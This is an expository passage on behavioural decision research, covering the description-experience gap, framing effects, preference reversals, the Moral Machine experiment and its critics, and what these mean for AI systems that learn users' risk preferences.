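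In the other two problems, both options were gambles. In one, 64 percent of readers but only 12 percent of samplers preferred a 2.5 percent chance of 32 points to a 25 percent chance of 3 points. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Only 25 people per group answered each problem, so each percentage is rough. But the samplers' choices closely matched those from an earlier partial-feedback experiment with the same problems (correlation 0.93), which suggests that the difference comes from seeing the outcomes rather than from choosing many times.

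### How large is the gap?

The gap is usually smaller than it was in Haifa. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets from the sampling version, in which 4,400 people chose from experience and 2,208 from description. On average, samplers were 9.7 percentage points more likely than readers to choose as if they gave the rare event too little weight. A second measure of the gap used prospect theory, a theory of choice that gives rare events extra weight, to predict people's choices. Its predictions were correct 13.4 points less often for samplers than for readers.

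These averages combine two kinds of problem. The gap was about 20 points when one option was a gamble and the other a certain amount, but about 7.5 when both options were gambles. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that both gambles may contain a rare event, so the effects partly cancel out. Wulff and colleagues estimate that 40 percent of the choices between two gambles could not have revealed a gap, compared with 13 percent of the choices between a gamble and a certain amount.

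This makes risk attitudes harder to measure, because the usual method is to offer a choice between a gamble and something certain. The Health and Retirement Study's job question has this form. For such choices, Wulff and colleagues found that the gap grew as the rarest outcome became less likely. The new job in the question has even odds of success and failure, so the gap should affect it less than a vignette about a 1 percent chance of a bad side effect, though it may still have some effect. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (2026) notes that people who read descriptions take more risks with losses than with gains, and that people who learn from experience can do the opposite.

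The gap between readers' and samplers' choices was about the same whether or not participants received money that depended on those choices, so it doesn't come from people answering carelessly when nothing is at stake. Payment could still affect the choices themselves by shifting both groups by the same amount.

### What a small sample leaves out

Most people stop sampling early. The median participant in Haifa pressed the buttons 15 times in total, and across the studies that let people stop when they liked, Wulff and colleagues found a median of 20. With so few draws, people often miss a rare event entirely. If an event has probability p on each draw, the chance of missing it in n independent draws is

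(1 − p)ⁿ

The median participant in Haifa drew seven times from the button with a 10 percent chance of 32 points. The chance of never seeing the 32 in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, so if all 25 samplers had drawn exactly seven times, about 12 would have missed it. Instead, 18 never saw it. Those 18 then chose between a button that always paid 3 points and one that had paid nothing every time they tried it.

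The same formula gives the number of draws a person needs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the event at least once, which is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. When p is small, this is about 3/p.

| Chance of the event on each draw | Chance of missing it in 7 draws | Chance of missing it in 20 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 48% | 12% | 29 |
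| 1% | 93% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 98% | 2,995 |

A doctor would need even more patients to learn about the side effects of vaccines this way. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff calculate that if the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has a seizure risk of 2 in 10,000, a doctor would have to give 23,024 injections for a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one seizure.

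Small samples can also mislead people who do see the event. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each press a button 20 times, with a 10 percent chance of the event on each press, so they see it twice on average. About 285 people see it exactly twice, 323 see it more often, and 392 see it once or never. The average over all 1,000 is correct because a few people see the event five or six times, but a person picked at random is more likely to have seen it too rarely than too often.

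People's choices followed what they had seen. Of the 19 samplers who saw the payoff of 32 less often than its probability implied, one chose the gamble, compared with four of the other six.

Small samples may also make people feel that they have seen enough. Wulff and colleagues found that the average payoffs samplers saw from the two options differed by a median of about 40 percent of the larger average, while the true expected values differed by only about 19 percent. After a few draws, a close choice often looks easy, and people have little reason to continue sampling.

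### The latest draws

Recency may further reduce the influence of rare events. Someone who gives more weight to her latest draws is in effect relying on a smaller sample, which probably doesn't include a rare event. To test for recency, Hertwig and colleagues split each person's draws into an earlier and a later half and used the average payoffs in each half to predict the final choice. The averages from the later half correctly predicted 75 percent of choices, and those from the earlier half 59 percent.

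Other experiments gave mixed results. Across them, Wulff and colleagues found that later draws predicted choices better than earlier ones, by about 4 to 8 percentage points, when participants decided for themselves when to stop, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Forgetting does not easily explain this, because people with a fixed number of draws usually made more of them and so had more to remember. A better explanation may be that people stop when one option has just done well, so the latest draws match the choice because they prompted it.

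A rare event may sometimes influence people's choices more after a long absence. In *Negative Recency in Experience-Based Risky Choice and the Description-Experience Gap*, Schlegelmilch, Wills and von Helversen discuss learners who expect such an event to become more likely as the trials go on. Recency, the tendency to give recent outcomes more weight, is therefore a weaker explanation of the gap than people never seeing the rare event, and it may partly be a by-product of how they decide when to stop sampling.

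### Weighting the odds

The third explanation is probability weighting, which means treating a probability in a choice as if it were larger or smaller than it is. Buchak's theory, in which a cautious person gives the better outcomes less weight, is one example. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people who read about a gamble usually raise small probabilities and lower large ones. Tversky and Kahneman later gave the weights this formula:

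w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Rare events count for more than their probability if γ is below 1, and for less if it is above 1. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, estimated a γ of 0.78 for people who read the probabilities and 1.22 for people who drew their own samples.

These two values are enough to reproduce the reversals in Haifa, even for a person whose utility is linear in points. With the readers' γ of 0.78, a 10 percent chance gets a weight of 0.15, so a 10 percent chance of 32 points is worth 4.8 points, more than a certain 3. With the samplers' γ of 1.22, the weight is 0.06 and the same gamble is worth 2.0. An 80 percent chance of 4 points is worth 2.9 with the readers' γ and 3.3 with the samplers', so here a reader should take the certain 3 and a sampler should gamble.

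A curved utility function can't explain the readers' choices so easily. By Holt and Laury's formula, a person accepts the 10 percent chance of 32 only if her r is below about 0.03, and the 80 percent chance of 4 only if it is below about 0.22. Anyone who accepts the first gamble should therefore accept the second, yet 48 percent of readers accepted the first and only 36 percent accepted the second. With groups of 25, that difference could be due to chance, but the problem is clearer in the choices about losses. If the same kind of curve applies to the size of a loss, anyone who risks losing 4 to avoid a certain loss of 3 should also risk losing 32. But 72 percent of readers risked losing 4, and only 36 percent risked losing 32.

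The samplers are harder to interpret because underweighting a rare event can mean two things. Some researchers compare the weight people give an event with its true odds. By that measure, someone who has never seen the event underweights it, though she may have weighted what she did see quite accurately. Other researchers compare the weight with the frequency people saw. Wulff and colleagues reviewed 32 analyses of this second kind and found underweighting in 12, overweighting in 14, and weaker overweighting than in description in another three. Klingebiel and Zhu's figure of 1.22 is also about the frequencies people saw, and its 95 percent interval of 0.97 to 1.64 is compatible with no distortion.

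Samplers may not be using probabilities at all. They can average what each button paid per press and choose the button with the higher average. Wulff and colleagues found that when people had seen every possible outcome, a median of 66 percent of their choices went to the option with the higher average in their sample. When people read descriptions, 55 percent went to the option with the higher expected value. If an assistant estimates a γ for someone who chooses by averages, the estimate is a convenient summary of her choices, but the assistant shouldn't assume that she has any particular feeling about small probabilities.

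### What remains when everyone knows the same

The gap remains when both groups have similar information, so missing events don't fully explain it. Wulff and colleagues found the gap in 3,681 choices where the frequencies people had seen were within a tenth of the true probabilities. It appeared in five of the six problems with enough choices to examine separately. De Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014) also concluded in *Beware of black swans* that a gap remains without sampling error.

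But two people who see the same percentage may not have the same information. Klingebiel and Zhu give the example of a manager who has seen five launches of a new kind of product, of which one earned $12 million and four earned nothing. Her old product is certain to earn $2 million. Another launch would earn more on average if its chance of success is above one in six. If she learns from a reliable source that the chance is 20 percent, she knows that the launch has the higher expected value. If she has only seen one success in five launches, and began by thinking that every success rate was equally likely, there is a 26 percent probability that the true rate is below one in six.

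This uncertainty wouldn't make a risk-neutral manager keep the old product. On the same assumptions, her best estimate of the chance of success is (1 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 29 percent, so the launch looks better to her than it would at a stated 20 percent. But a manager who dislikes uncertain odds, or who expected most launches to fail, might reasonably keep the old product after seeing the sample and launch the new one after reading the percentage.

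To separate what people learn from how they learn it, Klingebiel and Zhu added a third group to the usual two. In the usual groups, people either drew their own samples or read the frequencies from those samples presented as true probabilities. The added group saw the records of the draws without making any. Everyone knew which outcomes were possible, and the records stayed on the screen. Across two experiments with 513 people in total, about a third of the gap in choices between the usual groups lay between reading a record and reading a probability, and the rest lay between drawing a sample and reading its record. People who drew had 1.36 times the odds of choosing as if the rare event mattered too little, compared with people who read the record, but the 95 percent interval (0.96 to 1.95) includes no difference.

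At the University of Nottingham, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, separated more of the possible causes. Their 198 participants considered gambles in the form of decks of cards with two colours, one for each payoff. They learned about the decks in one of five ways:

- Some read the percentage of each colour.
- Some turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards in front of them when they chose.
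- Some did the same without the record, so they had to rely on memory.
- Some had the record but didn't know that they had seen the whole deck, which made the odds ambiguous.
- Some saw only 18 cards, in which the colours could not match the true odds.

For each of six gambles with a rare event, participants chose between the gamble and its expected value in cash. People who had read the percentages made choices consistent with overweighting rare events 9.35 percentage points more often than the other four groups together, close to Wulff and colleagues' average of 9.7. Cubitt and colleagues then compared groups that differed in only one respect. The only cause with a statistically significant effect by itself was that the rare colour appeared too seldom in the samples of 18 cards. The changes in presentation, memory and ambiguity all moved choices in the same direction as the overall gap,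 and with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Cubitt and colleagues also estimated decision weights, adjusting for the curvature of each person's utility function. An earlier version of the paper, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), gives the medians. People who read about a 2.5 percent chance of winning £16 treated it as nearly 10 percent. People who saw the whole deck and kept the record treated it as about 4 percent, and people without the record as about 2 percent. The difference between the readers and the group without a record was statistically significant. Poor memory could explain this difference, but so could a preference, because people who know they forget things may treat the odds as ambiguous and avoid the gamble.

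The groups that saw whole decks also generally gave rare events more weight than their probabilities, though less than the readers did. Experience may therefore weaken the overweighting, and small samples may then hide what is left of it. This explanation differs from the usual account of the gap, in which experience makes people neglect rare events.

In 2025, *The Experience-Experience Gap* added evidence that the gap depends on what people manage to learn. Participants learned through experience about chests with different payoffs, in two tasks. In the task that let them learn the whole distribution of payoffs, they preferred chests with a small chance of an unusually good result, as people generally do when they read descriptions. In the other, where they learned by making repeated choices, this preference disappeared or reversed. The comparison was exploratory, but it fits the Nottingham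 results.

### Inferring a preference from experience

Suppose one of the 18 samplers who never saw the 32 points chooses the certain 3, and an assistant that knows the true odds observes her choice. Using Holt and Laury's formula, the assistant infers that her r is above 0.03, which makes her at least slightly risk-averse. But she was comparing 3 points with a button that had given her nothing every time she sampled it. Anyone would have made that choice, whatever their r, so it is no evidence of her attitude to risk.

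The mistake would be hard to notice because the samplers' choices look sensible. The 80 percent chance of 4 points was accepted by 88 percent of them, and the 10 percent chance of 32 by 20 percent. The formula would predict these rates if most people's values of r lay between 0.03 and 0.22. A model that treated the samplers' ignorance as caution could therefore fit their choices well, and better than it fit the readers' choices.

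An assistant that learns from behaviour should therefore use the odds as the person saw them. Cubitt and colleagues describe a reanalysis of the Haifa data in which Craig Fox and Liat Hadar replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies people had seen. A weighting curve of the kind that fits choices from description then explained the samplers' choices reasonably well. To that extent, readers and samplers chose differently because they had different information, and there was no difference in preference for an assistant to learn.

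The gap that remains with equal information may or may not include a preference. A traveller who avoids an airline because she doesn't know how often it is late may dislike unknown odds. That is a real preference, but it gives an assistant with the airline's full record no reason to avoid the airline on her behalf. If she avoids the airline because she misremembers its record, the assistant should correct the mistake. She may also have learned something that a percentage can't convey, such as how miserable a night on an airport floor is. This hardly arises with the points and small sums of money used in the experiments, so they provide little evidence about it.

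Researchers have no agreed method for telling mistaken choices from legitimate risk preferences. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is clearly a mistake. The methods classified different choices as mistakes and had conflicting implications for people's real preferences. A developer who finds that described and experienced choices differ, even when people have the same information, therefore still has to decide which choice should count.

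### A user reads once and then lives with the results

Someone who uses an AI agent may have both a description of a risk and experience of it, so she fits neither of the two laboratory groups. She may read once that travelers miss a short connection 10 percent of the time, tell the agent that this is acceptable, and then take dozens of trips. Hertwig and Wulff conclude that when people have both, experience often outweighs the description. In one line of research they cite, warnings had more effect when people received them at the start than after a run of safe outcomes. They also report an analysis of 14 well-known anomalies in choices from description. Most of these anomalies disappeared or reversed after people made a few choices with feedback, even though they could still read the complete odds.

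The closest laboratory match for a traveler whose agent books her trips is a partial-feedback experiment in which participants first read a description of the options, then see only the outcome of each option they choose. Each trip has real consequences for the traveler, and she sees only what happened on the itinerary the agent booked. Unlike the participants, she might not choose each itinerary herself, so the agent also influences what she learns.

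If 100 users with the same attitude to risk read the same warning and each take seven trips with a short connection, about 48 will never miss a connection, 37 will miss one, and 15 will miss two or more, assuming the failures are independent. By the end of the year, the first group may find the warning exaggerated and the last group may want long layovers. If the developer asks for ratings after people have seen the consequences, a reward model could mistake differences that are mostly due to luck for differences in attitude to risk.

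The agent can avoid this mistake if it has access to all 100 users' results. Together they take 700 trips and miss about 70 connections, which is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 2 percentage points. The agent can then keep its estimate of the odds separate from its estimate of what each user wants. When a user who has had seven good trips asks for shorter connections, the agent can ask her whether she now cares less about missing a connection or has come to think she won't miss one.

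Bad luck can have a longer effect than good luck. Hertwig and Wulff describe the hot-stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid and never again sits on any lid, hot or cold. A user who misses her first short connection may tell the agent never to book another. If it obeys, she will have no good experiences to offset the bad one. Drivers, by contrast, usually have to keep driving. After a severe collision they are less likely to speed for about two months, but they return to their old habits as they complete more safe trips.

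The agent could give the user full feedback by telling her what would have happened on the itinerary it didn't book. The user with the bad first trip would then learn that most short connections work. But nine times out of ten, a careful user would learn that her long layover had been unnecessary. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, 999 out of 1,000 reports would make the precaution look like a waste of time, however serious the accident it was meant to prevent.

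## How much does the form of the question change the answer?

An agent can tell its user that travelers make 97 out of 100 short connections or that they miss 3 out of 100. Both statements describe the same risk. If she would accept it when told one but refuse it when told the other, her answer is a poor measure of how cautious she is.

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by wording that leaves the outcomes and probabilities the same. Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known example in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They told students that experts expected a disease to kill 600 people in the United States, and that the country had to choose between two programs. They described the programs to 152 students in terms of lives saved and to another 155 in terms of deaths.

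| Wording | Certain program | Risky program | Chose the certain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

In both rows, the certain program leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently with the other wording.

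Prospect theory's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that the wording of the question suggests which reference point to use. When the question is about lives saved, people start from 600 deaths and see every survivor as a gain, whereas when it is about deaths, they start from everyone being alive and see every death as a loss. Each further life saved or lost makes less difference than the one before.

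A square-root value curve is enough to show the reversal. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5/3, or 8.2, so the certain program wins. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, the certain loss of 400 is worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so the risky program wins. Probability weighting strengthens both preferences, because people give the one-third and two-thirds chances too little weight.

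An assistant that applied Holt and Laury's formula to the number of survivors would classify most students as risk-averse under one version of the question and risk-seeking under the other.

The effect is real, but usually smaller than it was in 1981. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples. They found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, or a gap of roughly 29 percentage points between the two wordings, compared with 1.13 standard deviations and 50 points in the original. The effect was statistically significant in 86 percent of the samples and about as large online as in the laboratory. Across more than 40 earlier studies of similar problems, 63 percent of people chose the certain option when it was a gain and 41 percent when it was a loss.

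The original result does not always replicate. Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, failed to replicate it during the COVID pandemic, when the problem must have seemed much less far-fetched, though other researchers succeeded at about the same time.

Wording affects moral judgments more generally. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations when different people read each wording. The studies showed signs of publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the estimate.

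### Do the two wordings mean the same thing?

Tversky and Kahneman regard the two versions of the disease problem as effectively identical. The psychologist David Mandel argues that many people read them differently, taking "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On this reading, the certain program could save more than 200 people if the question is about lives saved, and fewer than 200 if it is about deaths. Choosing that program would then be sensible only when the question is about lives saved.

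With the original wording, 58 percent of Mandel's participants chose the certain program when they read about lives saved, and 26 percent did when they read about deaths. When he added the word "exactly" before the numbers, the figures were 59 and 43 percent. The gap halved, but with only about 38 people per group, the reduction was not statistically significant. In another experiment, Mandel asked people how they had understood the numbers and found the framing effect only among those who read them as "at least".

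Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *"Exactly"*, repeated Mandel's procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even when the word "exactly" was included. A colleague of theirs always includes the word when he runs the experiment in class. Among 250 people over two years, 63 percent chose the certain program when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 25 percent chose it when they were described as deaths. Reading the numbers as "at least" may matter for some people, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the effect.

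The wordings could still convey subtly different information. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie point out that speakers don't choose descriptions at random. People tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. Similarly, an official who announces that 200 people will be saved may be hinting that this is a good result. The description of the certain program is also incomplete, because it gives only the number who live or the number who die, while the description of the risky program covers both possibilities. In an experiment published in 2001, the political scientist James Druckman described the certain program as 200 people saved and 400 dead, and the framing effect disappeared.

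*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* adds that people who break a rule of rational choice in a contrived experiment won't necessarily decide badly in their natural environment. This is a fair defence of the participants, but it leaves open which of their answers a developer should use. She can at least describe every outcome in terms of both gains and losses, as Druckman did, so that the question doesn't favour one reference point.

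### Splitting a decision into parts

A question can also influence the answer by dividing a decision into parts. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most students took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, and 73 percent did both. Only 3 percent gambled on the gain and accepted the sure loss. Adding up the payoffs shows that the 3 percent were right:

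| Combination | With 25% probability | With 75% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, gamble on the loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain, sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined payoffs to another 86 students, all of them chose the gamble that would either win $250 or lose $750. An assistant that asks about savings in one message and insurance in another could therefore follow both of its user's answers and still leave her worse off, by her own standards, than if it had done the opposite.

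Dividing a gamble into stages has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman gave three groups a choice between $30 and a less likely $45, and one participant in ten played for real money:

- In the simplest version, the $30 was certain and the $45 had an 80 percent chance. Here 78 percent chose the $30.
- In another version, the chances were 25 percent for the $30 and 20 percent for the $45. Only 42 percent chose the $30.
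- In the two-stage version, participants had a 75 percent chance of leaving with nothing. If they got through, they would receive either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, but they had to choose in advance. This time 74 percent chose the $30.

Multiplying the probabilities across the stages gives a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45. When participants read those odds directly, only 42 percent chose the $30. By Holt and Laury's formula, a person should choose the $30 in all three versions if her r is above about 0.45, and in none if it is lower. Tversky and Kahneman call this inconsistency a pseudocertainty effect. People ignore the stage that their choice can't influence, so the $30 feels certain although it isn't.

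Travel plans often come in stages too. An assistant could ask its user what she would want for her second flight if the first one lands on time, or it could quote the odds for the whole journey. If she is like these students, she will sound more cautious when asked about the second flight.

### Choosing and pricing

The kind of answer that people have to give matters as well. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets that had about the same expected value. In each pair, one bet offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a smaller chance of a large prize. Many participants chose the bet with the better odds but put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. (Tversky and Kahneman use the same term for choices that flip with the wording.)

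For example, suppose a woman can choose between a 90 percent chance of $10 and a 30 percent chance of $30. Both are worth $9 on average, and she picks the $10 bet. When asked what each bet is worth to her, she says $8 for the $10 bet and $10 for the $30 bet. Under Holt and Laury's formula, her choice implies an r above 0, her price for the $10 bet implies an r of about 0.53, and her price for the $30 bet implies an r of about −0.10. She looks cautious by the first two measures and slightly risk-seeking by the third.

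An agent that took all three answers literally could lose her money without taking any risk. It could buy the $30 bet for $10, swap it for the $10 bet that she prefers, and sell that for $8. She would then have neither bet and $2 less than she started with.

A common explanation is that people who have to put a price on a bet start from the prize, which is also an amount of money, and don't adjust enough for the odds. When they choose between two bets, the odds have more influence. Slovic concluded more broadly that people often construct a preference while answering, partly from considerations that the form of the question suggests.

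This may partly explain why Holzmeister and Stefan got different values of r from different tasks. If Slovic is right, more careful versions of those tasks may still give different values.

Some preferences don't depend on the question in this way. All 86 students who saw the combined payoffs agreed, and people hardly ever wavered over kidney patients when one patient had the stronger claim. The form of the question probably matters most when people have to trade one consideration against another at a rate they have never had a reason to work out.

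### Forty million accidents

The Moral Machine is the largest attempt to learn from the public how an AI should make such trade-offs. The website shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either way somebody dies. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer in each of 13 such accidents per session. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

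The accidents varied in nine ways: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, legal crossing or jaywalking, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. For each, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely visitors were to spare one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else in the scene. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones. They also strongly preferred sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Their preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status were weaker.

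Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers should simply adopt these preferences. In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed rules that prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. But Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special protection will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices one.

Several of the same researchers had already gone further. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.25 million of the comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could make the decision for the car. They intended it only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the accident and every legal rule had failed to settle the matter. It works in four steps:

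1. Visitors to the website compare pairs of accidents.
2. A statistical model estimates what each visitor cares about. It describes an outcome x by 23 numbers, such as how many elderly women die and whether the victims are passengers, and gives the visitor a weight for each number. The vector of weights is β.
3. The system averages the weights of all 1.3 million visitors.
4. In an emergency, the car multiplies the average weights by the numbers that describe each possible outcome, adds up the results, and picks the outcome with the highest total.

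In the second step, the probability that a visitor prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a close relative of the Bradley-Terry formula, with a bell curve in place of the logistic curve. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under the averaged model, a wide range of common voting rules would all accept the outcome with the highest total, so the car doesn't need to hold an election in a split second.

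Decisions made by averaging matched those of a vote among the models of individual visitors 98.2 percent of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1 percent when there were ten. This comparison shows how much the averaging loses, but it tests only the third step, since nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have decided about a new accident. The individual models are probably rough. The average visitor made about 14 comparisons, and in a simulation with simpler outcomes, models trained on 30 comparisons per person picked the right winner 84.3 percent of the time.

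Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out across so many voters. That is reasonable for careless clicks, which err in different directions. But if the question's format biases everyone's answers in the same direction, collecting more answers won't reduce the bias.

Other critics objected to how the data were used. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad had called the original experiment purely descriptive, although he and two of his co-authors helped propose the voting system. Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) replies that a credible decision is not necessarily an ethical one.

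*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) criticises the averaging. Averaging can mean that a minority never gets its way. If 60 percent of voters give young lives a weight of +1 and 40 percent give them a weight of −1, the average is +0.2, and the car saves the younger person in every accident where nothing else differs. Voters with consistent answers also move the average further, because the model assigns a larger weight to a voter who always spares the young than to one who does so three times out of four.

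### The missing option

A visitor who thinks a car should ignore gender can't say so on the Moral Machine. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much the lack of such an option changes people's answers. They asked 2,352 people, in samples designed to resemble the American and British populations, directly how to program self-driving cars. Half had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men, and the other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

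With only two options, the results closely matched those of the Moral Machine, and 87.7 percent of respondents chose to save women over men. When equal treatment was added as a third option, 97.9 percent chose it. A reward model fitted to the two-option answers would score saving women about 1.96 points higher than saving men, since ln(87.7/12.3) = 1.96. It would learn a strong preference that almost no one expressed when they could choose equal treatment.

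People might have liked the third option only because it didn't mention killing, so Bigman and Gray reworded it in a second survey of 843 Americans. The car would now decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Majorities still chose this option for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent now wanted to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. In a third survey, 89.9 percent preferred a car that considers only the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considers age, gender and status.

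Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, agreed that the method can affect the results but defended their own. The two outcomes of each Moral Machine accident differed in at least two ways, so a visitor who wanted to ignore age could base her choice on something else. If millions had done this, age would have come out as unimportant. They also thought Bigman and Gray's wording was loaded, because equal treatment could just as well be described as the view that the car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Even the milder change between the first two surveys had lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

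Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after the 13 accidents. It had a slider for each of the nine preferences, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who used the page, equality was the most common answer for gender and fitness, but not for age, the number of lives or legal crossing. The slider answers clearly conflicted with the accident choices only on social status. People had tended to spare high-status characters in the accidents, but on the sliders they most often treated high and low status equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that people's choices in the accidents showed a bias that they would not want a car to act on.

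The sliders are useful evidence because they don't need a phrase for equal treatment. But each slider started at the position the website had estimated from the visitor's forced choices, which may have influenced where she left it. Awad and colleagues looked separately at people who had moved a given slider and found much the same pattern, though these people had also seen the starting position.

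The reply also allows for something close to Slovic's view, that people's preferences about such accidents may still be fragmented and inconsistent.

### Equal treatment by which rule?

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that what people want should be called "impartiality" rather than "equality". Impartiality means only that certain facts about the victims don't influence the decision. A car that ignores gender still needs a rule for deciding whom to hit. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between men and women from one accident to the next. Staying on course is impartial, but it doesn't give the person in front of the car an equal chance of survival.

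These rules can lead to very different results. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that will kill both a mother and her child if it stays on course, but only the mother or only the child if it swerves. A car that always stays on course kills both. Choosing at random among all three outcomes might also kill both, so a sensible rule would first exclude that outcome and then choose at random between the other two.

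In an experiment by Paulo and colleagues, 102 people answered nine questions, which combined three pairs of victims with three impartial rules. Each time, they could save one person, save the other, or apply the rule. They chose the rule 76 percent of the time when it was to stay on course, 67 percent when it was a random choice, and 61 percent when it was to alternate. Paulo and colleagues conclude that people mainly want impartiality and that inaction is the most attractive way to achieve it. But someone who dislikes the idea of a car swerving into a person may give the same answer as someone who wants impartiality.

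How much people cared about impartiality depended on the victims. The table compares these results with those of Bigman and Gray's first two surveys.

| How people could express equal treatment | Chose it for young and old | Chose it for men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both groups equally | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 61.1% | 92.6% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41.2% | 89.5% |

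The samples differ, so the wording may not explain all of the change. Large majorities reject a role for gender in every row, and the slider responses show the same result. For age, however, the majority view reverses between the two columns. A developer who wanted to know whether cars should protect children first could get either answer, depending on the wording she chose. Surveying more people would make her more confident in that answer without correcting for the effect of the wording.

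### From certain deaths to small risks

The outcomes in all of these driving cases are certain. Noothigattu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their data, which contain no probabilities and no degrees of harm. Awad and colleagues also acknowledge that harm is more often possible than certain, and that cars then have to divide the risk among the people on the road.

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist. If it stays in the middle of its lane, the cyclist has a 4 in 10 million chance of a serious injury and an oncoming driver has a 1 in 10 million chance. If it moves over, each of them has a 3 in 10 million chance. Staying in the middle gives the lower total risk, and moving over divides the risk equally. Both choices are impartial, because neither depends on who the two people are. Everyone who chose equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's survey could agree that gender is irrelevant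 and still disagree about where the car should drive.

The most popular rule in the 2025 experiment doesn't help much here either, because a car in ordinary traffic, unlike one with failed brakes, has no set course to stay on. It is always choosing a position and a speed, and every choice gives some people more risk and others less.

For *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of everyday traffic and asked how a self-driving car should move. Participants did not want the car to minimize the chance of a collision, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. Nobody could have predicted this from the Moral Machine data, which contain no small risks to trade off. Surveys about small risks have their own problem, though, because people find it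 hard to take the size of such risks into account.

### What is a smaller risk worth?

Economists often ask people how much they would pay to reduce a small risk. If a person would pay $100 to reduce her chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, she should be willing to pay nearly $500 to reduce it by 5 in 10,000, as long as the payment is small compared with her income. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed such surveys in 1999 and found that, where the surveys allowed a test, the amounts people offered usually rose proportionally much less than the reduction in risk.

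Suppose she offers $100 for the smaller reduction and only $130 for the larger one. Dividing each payment by the change in probability gives the amount she would spend per death prevented, which is $1 million by her first answer and $260,000 by her second. Now suppose an agent is considering a $50 safety feature for her car that would lower her risk by 1 in 10,000. The agent should buy the feature if it uses the first figure, which makes the reduction worth $100 to her, but not if it uses the second, which makes it worth $26.

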